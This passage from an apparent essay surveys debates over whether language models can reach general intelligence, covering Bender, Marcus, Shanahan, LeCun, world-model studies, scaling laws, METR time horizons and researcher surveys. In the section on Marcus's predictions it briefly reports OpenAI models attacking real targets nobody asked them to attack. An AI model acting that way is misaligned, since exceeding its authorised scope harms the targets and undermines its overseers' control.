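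*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports an experiment that put a language model in something like the octopus's position. The experimenters showed it only sequences of actions and the observations that followed, from seven small simulated environments, with no names, descriptions or rewards. It inferred the structure of every environment, including the fact that only part of the scene was visible at a time. However, the experimenters judged its descriptions by eye, and it may have recalled some of the environments from its training. Only one environment helps to rule that out, because the experimenters had written its code themselves. Unlike O, the model also began with everything it had learned from human writing.

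Even a perfect grasp of structure would not let O pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, and Bender and Koller treat that failure as decisive. But they use the bear story both to argue that O lacks understanding and to predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. If a later chatbot gave A good advice about her sticks, Bender and Koller could still say that it understands nothing, since A does the interpreting. Their objection would then place no limit on what such a program can do. This matters for the argument over dangerous AI because a working exploit breaks into a server whether or not the program that wrote it understands anything.

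Marcus agreed with Bender that GPT "has no idea how the world works", but disagreed with her about the role of chance. He took her to be suggesting something like monkeys at typewriters, and objected that monkeys would need billions of years to produce the passage about churros, while GPT produced fluent and vaguely plausible prose all the time. He credited the people who wrote the training text, because they were writing about real things and so the pieces that GPT pasted together had once made sense.

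Marcus's position is closer to Bender and Koller's on this point than his essay implies, since their octopus is an expert in patterns and nothing like a monkey. They differ more over the remedy. Marcus wanted a system that keeps track of bindings and applies rules to every case, while Bender and Koller held that no system would be enough without data that connect words to the world.

### Shanahan's middle position

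Murray Shanahan, who worked on AI at Imperial College London and Google's DeepMind laboratory, took a position between the enthusiasts and the critics. In his December 2022 paper *Talking About Large Language Models*, he argued that someone who asks a language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given how people write. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. But Shanahan distinguished knowing which words usually follow from knowing that Armstrong walked on the Moon, and he advised against casually saying that a model "knows" or "believes" things.

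He did not conclude that such models must be weak, and he allowed that training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve a richer description. His main point was that a language model alone cannot compare its words with the world, but a larger system built around it might be able to. If engineers connect the model to a database, a camera or a robot, words such as "knows" gradually become more appropriate. This makes the question easier to investigate, because researchers can examine what a particular system is able to check instead of asking whether language models as a class understand.

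### LeCun: thin data and growing errors

LeCun's best-known comment about ChatGPT was about engineering. In January 2023 he said, "In terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative" (NYU Tandon, *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*). Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar models, according to Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* He later said he was not criticising OpenAI and only wanted to correct the public's belief that it was far ahead of everyone else (Carpenter, 2023, *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’*).

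This was largely right as a claim about technique. It reveals little about capability, because engineers can get new abilities from an old method by using more data and computing power, and a brilliant new method may achieve nothing useful. It also gives no reassurance about danger. If half a dozen companies have the same technique, any of them could build a dangerous successor, and holding back one company would not be enough.

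LeCun's deeper objection was that text contains too little of what people know. Before ChatGPT's release, he and Jacob Browning had argued in *AI and the limits of language*, an essay about Google's chatbot LaMDA, that a system trained on words and sentences alone will never reach a human level of understanding. According to The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*, they reasoned that much of what people know, and everything that animals know, was never put into words. Knowing how hard to grip an egg is an example. LeCun has since said that existing systems understand the world less well than a housecat, and called training by next-word prediction "kind of a hack", according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*.

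He also calculates that a child's brain receives about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data in the first four years of life, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. A person would need some 400,000 years to read that text. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes his conclusion that training only on text is "never going to get to human-level AI".

Counting bytes is a poor way to measure knowledge, because most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, while text is already condensed. People born blind receive none of this visual data and still reason and talk as well as anyone else. They learn through touch, hearing and movement, so their example doesn't show that text is enough, only that the quantity of visual data isn't what matters. LeCun's argument is stronger without the calculation. Some knowledge comes from acting and seeing what happens, and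 a system that has only read about actions may lack it. Missing that knowledge would affect a kitchen robot far more than a program that writes code.

LeCun set out his other argument a few months after ChatGPT's release, for a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. A Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces his steps. The argument assumes that every token has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, whatever came before it. The answer is then still correct after one token with probability 1 − e. These probabilities multiply, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

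With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a chance of about 0.004%. If better training cuts e to 0.001, the chance at 1,000 tokens rises to 37%, but at 10,000 tokens it is again about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that training can reduce the problem but not remove it. He had complained in January 2023 that learning from human feedback "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes", in a post quoted by Digital Trends' *The AI expert at Meta has some harsh criticism of ChatGPT*. In his slides he went further, writing of language models, "They are not controllable," according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

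The algebra is correct, but it describes a real system only if errors are independent and nothing can undo them (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself.

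LeCun's formula assumes that an answer never gets back on track once it has gone wrong. Suppose instead that it recovers with probability r at each step, perhaps because the model writes a correction. If pₙ is the probability of being on track after n tokens, then pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₙ + r(1 − pₙ), which reduces to LeCun's formula when r = 0. When r is greater than 0, pₙ settles at r/(r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is about 91%, at both 100 and 1,000 tokens.

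Checking helps even when the model cannot repair its own mistakes. With e = 0.01 again, regenerating a whole 1,000-token answer until it was right would take about 23,000 attempts on average. With a reliable check after every 100 tokens, each piece can be regenerated separately and takes an average of 2.7 attempts, so the whole answer takes about 27 short attempts. The total work then grows in proportion to the length of the answer instead of exponentially.

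This reply depends on a way to recognise errors. A programmer can run the code, and proof-checking software can test each step of a proof, but a reader can't tell from the biography alone that the model has invented the poet's date of birth. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for long factual answers that nobody checks.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones, then let it continue from its own predictions. Small errors compounded until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. The researchers then added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from imperfect data, and its long-range predictions became far more accurate.

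A more radical remedy is to score a whole answer at once, as energy-based models do, so that no single token commits the system to a particular answer. LeCun has long favoured such models. But *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that turning the scores into probabilities means adding them up over every possible answer, which is infeasible for long texts.

### What networks learn from sequences

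All three critics claimed that prediction teaches a network patterns in sequences without teaching it about what produces them. Experimenters can test this claim against the alternative, that the network builds a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they behave.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the discs they trap. They trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, with each square as one word in a vocabulary of 60, and never saw a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they left out of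 the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

The researchers then looked for the board inside the network. They used a probe, a second, smaller network trained to read a fact from the first one's internal activity. Their best probe misread a square 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when reading an untrained network. A network could contain this information without using it, so they altered the internal activity until the probe read one square differently. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the moves legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had had no effect. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

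This is strong evidence against the view that prediction can teach only surface patterns. Later work supported the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported a simpler form of the board representation in the same network, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found board layouts in seven different language models, with up to 99% accuracy. Still, Othello has a small board and exact rules, and the original network was trained on millions of complete games.

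Making legal moves is also a weak test of understanding. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full, even though it doesn't track where the discs are.

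They applied stricter tests to networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route was a list of directions, such as north or east, between two of 4,580 intersections. A network trained on shortest routes almost always chose a legal turn, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Two journeys that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same onward routes, but the network scored only 10% on a test of this. A driver with an accurate map could also find another way after a detour, but when the experimenters replaced 1% of the network's turns with random legal detours, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% of turns replaced, it fell to 8%.

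Training data made a large difference. A network trained on random wanderings through the city still produced valid routes 97% of the time when detours replaced half its turns. But even the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets, some of which passed over others. They also found that the Othello network Li and colleagues had trained on random games passed the stricter tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Good players make similar moves, just as shortest routes use the same streets, so training data of either kind covers less of the game or the city.

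A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The network's answers instead fitted a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. In Othello, networks often reconstructed the board wrongly but still got the legal moves right, apparently because they had learned only as much about the board as they needed for prediction.

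Liu and colleagues traced the failure in physics to the earlier team's choice to divide each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. The network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring positions are close together, and it learned this imperfectly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added the noise described above. Their network represented the shape of each orbit's ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had described it, when it had 100 past positions to work from, and Newton's forces almost exactly when it had only the last two.

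So a network trained only to predict can learn the right law. But Liu and colleagues chose a design to suit the law they already had in mind. When the network was given more data about the past, it learned Kepler's ellipses instead, which gave better long-range predictions. The researchers concluded that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

These were small networks in artificial worlds, and evidence about large language models is more mixed. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites work that found geographical coordinates inside such models, and other work that found failures in tracking changes over several steps. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which current language models wrote explicit, runnable models of simple games. Of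 the 134 game models that passed the basic checks, only 28 exactly matched the reference version. The mismatches were mostly due to structure the language models had added. An addition is not always a mistake, and what a language model writes down may differ from what it represents internally. Even so, the result suggests that working output is not enough to infer an accurate world model.

### LeCun's position in 2026

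LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI, a company that builds world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. He reportedly raised $1 billion for it (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), so he now has a financial interest in his view being right, as Altman does in the opposing view.

His technical claim has become more specific. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language. As evidence, he pointed out that no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, while a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that learn physical cause and effect and can predict the results of their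 own actions.

This view may prove right about robots, and about AGI if the definition includes physical work. But it gives little reason to doubt what Altman wrote about cybersecurity, because breaking into computers mostly involves reading and writing code, and LeCun accepts that language models do this well.

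## Whether larger models would overcome the failures

In December 2022, Altman wrote that many reactions to ChatGPT took one of two forms. Some people said it was AGI, which he called "obviously not close, lol". Others said that "this approach can't really go that much further". In response to the second view, he advised people to "trust the exponential", a trend he described as "flat looking backwards, vertical looking forwards".

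Anything that doubles at regular intervals fits that description at every point on its curve, so the description can't be used to work out how far away a goal is. That depends on the doubling time and the size of the gap. If ability doubles every year, AGI is ten years away if it needs 1,000 times as much ability, and 20 years away if it needs a million times as much. Altman gave neither number, and he did not say what was growing exponentially.

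### What scaling laws predict

What researchers could predict best in 2022 was a model's loss, the average of −log p that training lowers. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other values from smaller training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because the next word a person writes is never completely predictable.

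The exponents α and β are both close to 0.3, so a tenfold increase in both N and D roughly halves the second and third terms. Computing grows with N times D, so this takes about 100 times as much of it. If the two terms add up to 0.4, using 100 times the computing reduces their sum to about 0.2, and using 10,000 times reduces it to about 0.1. Each 100-fold increase in computing therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before.

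Even a small reduction in prediction error can produce a large gain in ability, so a skill can seem to appear suddenly when prediction has improved smoothly. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time.

The formula doesn't predict which skills a model will gain, or when. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects very little of it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to nearly 100%. Its loss falls by less than 0.0005, which is far too little to notice.

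People who build the models describe the same gap. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff saying that they can predict the loss and that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In 2022, scaling laws were good evidence that larger models would predict text better, but the claim that better prediction would remove ChatGPT's failures rested on experience with earlier models.

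### The failures that the next model fixed

In mid-2022, the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. A company releases an impressive model, and somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that they require true intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model of the same kind can do those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

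Alexander tested this with Marcus's examples. Marcus had asked GPT-2 how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another, and it answered five. An updated GPT-3 answered three. Alexander marked that model as getting five to seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It also scored four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. In one of these, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and the original GPT-3 had continued the story with the drinker's death.

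In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given question had risen, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He thought the newer models had only absorbed more text about how people use words and still had no model of the world, so anyone who tried could still make them fail.

His collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had retried only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he could detect improvements but not new mistakes. Chance could also look like improvement, because a model's answers vary between attempts. A model that randomly gets every question right half the time will fail about six questions out of 12, then get about three of those six right on a second try without having improved. When Davis compared the two versions of GPT-3 on the full set of questions, he found a much smaller gain, and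 some answers had got worse.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. In his second post for Astral Codex Ten, he disputed what Marcus inferred from such failures, arguing that they were no reason to conclude that a brain-sized network would fail. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, GPT-3 about 100 billion, and the human brain perhaps 100 trillion, an estimate that Alexander himself called irresponsible. On those figures, GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, but better than GPT-2, which was 100,000 times smaller. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%.

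Alexander was "close to 50-50" on whether a network could develop a world model just by growing and seeing more data. He gave a 66% chance that a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning before 2030.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and answered the old prompts correctly, according to *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*. OpenAI could have trained it on those well-known questions, though it also answered a few reworded ones correctly. Alexander was right that the next model would fix most individual failures, but Marcus had already conceded much of that. He claimed that the failures share a cause that scaling cannot remove. If so, the failure rate of new models should not approach zero. Neither man measured that rate, so a few dozen examples could not settle the matter.

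### Marcus's seven predictions about GPT-4

On 25 December 2022, Marcus published a more specific forecast in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*. He guaranteed that GPT-4 would amaze people and listed seven problems it would still have. The verdicts in the table below are judgements, and the evidence for them follows the table.

| Prediction | GPT-4 in 2023 | Systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
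| It will make foolish errors that are hard to foresee | Right | Right, though on harder tasks |
| Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world will be unreliable | Right | Largely wrong for mathematics, still right for some tasks that need judgement |
| Fluent hallucinations will be common and easy to induce | Right | Partly right |
| Other programs will not be able to rely on its output | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
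| It will not, by itself, be a general intelligence that can take on any task | Right | Right |
| Alignment, getting a system to do what people want, will remain unsolved | Right | Right |
| Scaling alone will help only up to a point, and trustworthy AGI will need more structured systems | Too early to judge | Partly right so far |

GPT-4's exam results were the best evidence against Marcus. In *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, he called its scores on American admission tests for universities and law schools astonishing, and noted that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much a high score reflected skill and how much it reflected familiarity with the questions. Exams also consist of short, self-contained questions, while Marcus's prediction about reasoning was mainly about longer and more complicated situations.

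His other criticisms of GPT-4 matched his forecasts. The model still made things up, and hallucination was "rampant" when Microsoft used it in its Bing search engine. Developers could connect it to other software, as the education site Khan Academy had already done, but could not count on predictable results.

Researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, were more impressed. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of GPT-4 on tasks from mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields. They concluded that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI. Because they called it incomplete, their conclusion is compatible with Marcus's fifth prediction, which denied only that GPT-4 could take on arbitrary tasks. They also suggested that further progress might need something beyond next-word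 prediction, which is close to his seventh prediction.

By late 2026 his second and fourth predictions fit the evidence much less well. Models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They also spend hours issuing commands to other programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next, as they did when they took over the simulated company networks. His description of GPT-4 as a "turbocharged pastiche generator", good for brainstorming and first drafts, does not describe these systems.

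The failures of 2026 often involve judgement. The research nonprofit METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their errors remain hard to predict, as GPT-5.6 Sol's uneven record at hacking illustrates.

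Language models still hallucinate, too. Claude has invented login details, and Mythos Preview has raised false alarms about curl, though these examples don't show how common the problem is. No language model does every physical job either, and LeCun gives driving as an example.

Alignment is the easiest of the seven to judge. OpenAI's models attacked real targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and Anthropic co-founder Kaplan still writes of "our uncertainties about alignment" (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

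Marcus's record for 2023 is therefore good. Shortly before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he republished his list of forecasts with the new model's name substituted. In *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, he said he had been "right on the money" in the original. He had cut a few lines, including the forecast that the model would not give reliable medical advice.

The record is weaker evidence of who was right on scaling. Most of the predictions are that a fault will persist, with no frequency given, so even a model with far fewer faults could fulfil them. Alexander also expected GPT-4 to have many faults, which is why he refused the bet, so their presence does not favour either man. The two disagree about how quickly the faults shrink and why.

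### How long a task the models can complete

METR measures progress by time horizon. Its testers give models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They fit a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. If a person needs time t, the chance is 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, and METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by the time a person would need, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster.

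In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Those two points make k about 0.8, which implies a 17% chance of success on a 16-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% figure does not describe its chance of success on each two-hour task. Marcus had predicted this kind of unevenness, which here appeared on much longer tasks than counting trophies.

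METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, and eightfold if they double every four. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

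The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than any individual horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the estimates of human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

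The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in horizons may therefore represent less progress than it appears to.

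A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can score most of them, while ordinary jobs depend on colleagues, unstated knowledge and goals that are hard to score. The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from models' benchmark scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the inference, but it is still too large to treat a time horizon as the length of job one can hand over to a model.

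METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. It covers driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, among others. So the evidence supports both a broad trend of improvement and Marcus's complaint that success on a test overstates reliability at work.

### What raised performance after 2024

A new kind of training was probably the most important change. Developers give a model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests that the code must pass. The model writes out its working and an answer, usually many times, and a program marks the results. Training then makes the model more likely to use the kinds of working that led to correct answers. The known answers and tests provide the source of truth that OpenAI said in 2022 was missing from reinforcement learning.

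This training produced the reasoning models, which often give better answers when a developer uses more computing on each question. Developers also gave models tools, such as the ability to run their own code. When the code fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. LeCun's argument about compounding errors leaves out this kind of check.

The timing fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived over roughly the same period.

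OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, one of the company's early reasoning models, had about the same loss after pretraining, the initial training on text. But GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

The changes happened at the same time, so it is harder to say how much each contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes one index that showed no speed-up. On that index, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on such conditions, so the result suggests that some of the progress depends on having room to try things out. The faster growth might also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining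 in the amount of computing it used. Once it had caught up, progress would be less than a year ahead of the older trend.

AI now also contributes to its own development, though the size of the effect is in dispute. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

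The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still growing in late 2026. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may just have got its gains from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Public scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

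### The sudden fall in loss

OpenAI's loss figures of November 2026 made pretraining important to the argument again. Pachocki (2026) published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to argue that AI developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI had tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on its own private code, which the models could not have memorised because the company keeps it out of their training data.

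*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the measure uses natural logarithms. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of about 17% a year after it. Steady growth in computing would not produce this acceleration, since scaling laws predict smaller and smaller reductions in loss. OpenAI must have increased its computing much faster, found better data or methods, or changed something that affects the measurement.

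gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that several delayed gains arrived together. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If so, the steep line is partly a matter of catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz adds that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI had changed how it divides text into tokens, though he doubts that the break is an illusion.

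Broader measures of ability did not show the same jump. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, which would weaken the link between loss and performance. They presented this only as a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

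### Was this scaling?

Marcus can make a good case from these figures. In his seventh prediction, "scaling" meant building bigger models until they absorb the entire internet. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so its large gains over that period came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, as Mowshowitz points out. The biggest pretraining runs of early 2025 were also disappointing. According to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 did not seem qualitatively much better than models trained with far less computing power.

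Language models' use of tools also supports Marcus's case. In 2022 he praised hybrid systems that join a language model to software that follows exact rules, and a model that uses a Python program for arithmetic is a loose example.

Supporters of scaling reply that the newer methods are also a form of scaling. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a passage Willison quotes that one now has to count the computing used both to train a model and to answer each question. Pachocki argues that most of the other techniques use intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On this view, reinforcement learning made o3 better at using abilities it had already gained in pretraining. The renewed fall in loss also shows that pretraining had not reached its limit.

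Clark's definition could make the claim impossible to refute. Every successful method uses computing, so if any use of more computing counts as scaling, any success will confirm the claim. Even pretraining has not improved through size alone. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved the models as much as using 12 times as much computing would have, and better model designs and training methods improved them as much as using 3.7 times as much. Their models were much smaller than commercial ones, so the proportions may differ for the largest models.

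Marcus was therefore right that developers would need more than bigger models trained on more text, at least to progress as fast as they did. Nobody knows whether pretraining alone would have achieved the same results later, because no company tried it. Marcus was less accurate about what else developers would need. He expected systems with more built-in knowledge and explicit machinery for reasoning and planning, but developers mostly let the network learn to reason by trial and error. Alexander had given a 66% chance that AGI would arrive without a shift to the hand-built systems Marcus favours, and progress so far has come without one.

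Altman's forecast required less than either man's theory, only that some method keep improving the models, and several did. But the gains have been greatest where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research question, where success is hard to define or takes years to confirm. A trend measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how soon those failures will go away.

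## How divided AI researchers were, and how divided they are now

The few prominent people quoted so far can't show what a field of many thousands believed. Surveys are a better guide, although their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who answers them.

### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and asks, among other things, when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It counts HLMI as achieved once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. It asks respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to consider only whether such machines are feasible, even if nobody uses them,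 and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

This standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI. A program that could do any office job would not be HLMI if people could still wire a house better or more cheaply than a machine.

In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, 738 researchers took part in a survey. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, put those dates at 2027 and 2047. The 50% date had moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then moved another 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that AI Impacts counted between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

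A change in who answered the survey doesn't seem to explain the shift. AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two conferences to five conferences and a journal, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The forecasts for particular skills are more puzzling, because researchers' estimates of when AI would manage the same 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average between the two surveys, and eleven moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected within about ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the events of 2023 apparently changed researchers' expectations of AI as a whole more than their expectations of what it would do next.

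In his reply to Musk, Altman wrote that AGI *could* arrive within ten years. Earlier in 2022, researchers had given a harder milestone a 10% chance of being reached by 2029, so the possibility he raised was well within the range of opinion in his field. But anyone who thought he meant that AGI would *probably* arrive by 2032 was crediting him with a much bolder view than the average researcher held.

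AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle describes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but at least one forecast moved later. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. The 2023 forecast was about 2050. AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026.

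### How thousands of answers become one curve

Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance of HLMI by 2033, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to the three pairs. This smooth curve has two adjustable numbers, starts at zero today and can rise early or late, quickly or slowly. Two numbers usually can't match three points exactly, so the curve only passes near them. It also always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never be possible.

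The last step is to average everyone's curves year by year. The combined forecast reaches 50% in the year when the average probability is 50%.

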